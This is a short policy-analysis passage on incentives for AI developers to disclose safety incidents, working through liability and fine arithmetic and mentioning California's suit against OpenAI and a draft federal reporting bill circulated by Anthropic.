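Without the duty to notify, the developer will not spend $6m to save $4m, even though the system would prevent $24m of harm. With the duty, the system saves the developer much more than it costs. But if the law did not compensate financial loss, the system would save the developer nothing in damages even with the duty, and the developer's only reasons to buy it would be reputation and the risk of regulation.

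Liability also makes developers more reluctant to disclose. In this example, a developer would pay $3m if it notified the victim of a break-in and an expected $0.5m if it did not, so hiding the break-in saves $2.5m on average. If there is a 10% chance that the concealment is exposed, the fine has to exceed $25m to make disclosure cheaper. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $1m a day would take 25 days to reach that level.

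OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents by the time California sued, but the state says more than 80 had occurred. The company says it has notified dozens of outside organisations. A draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting. A report to the department would help a victim claim compensation only if somebody then told the victim.
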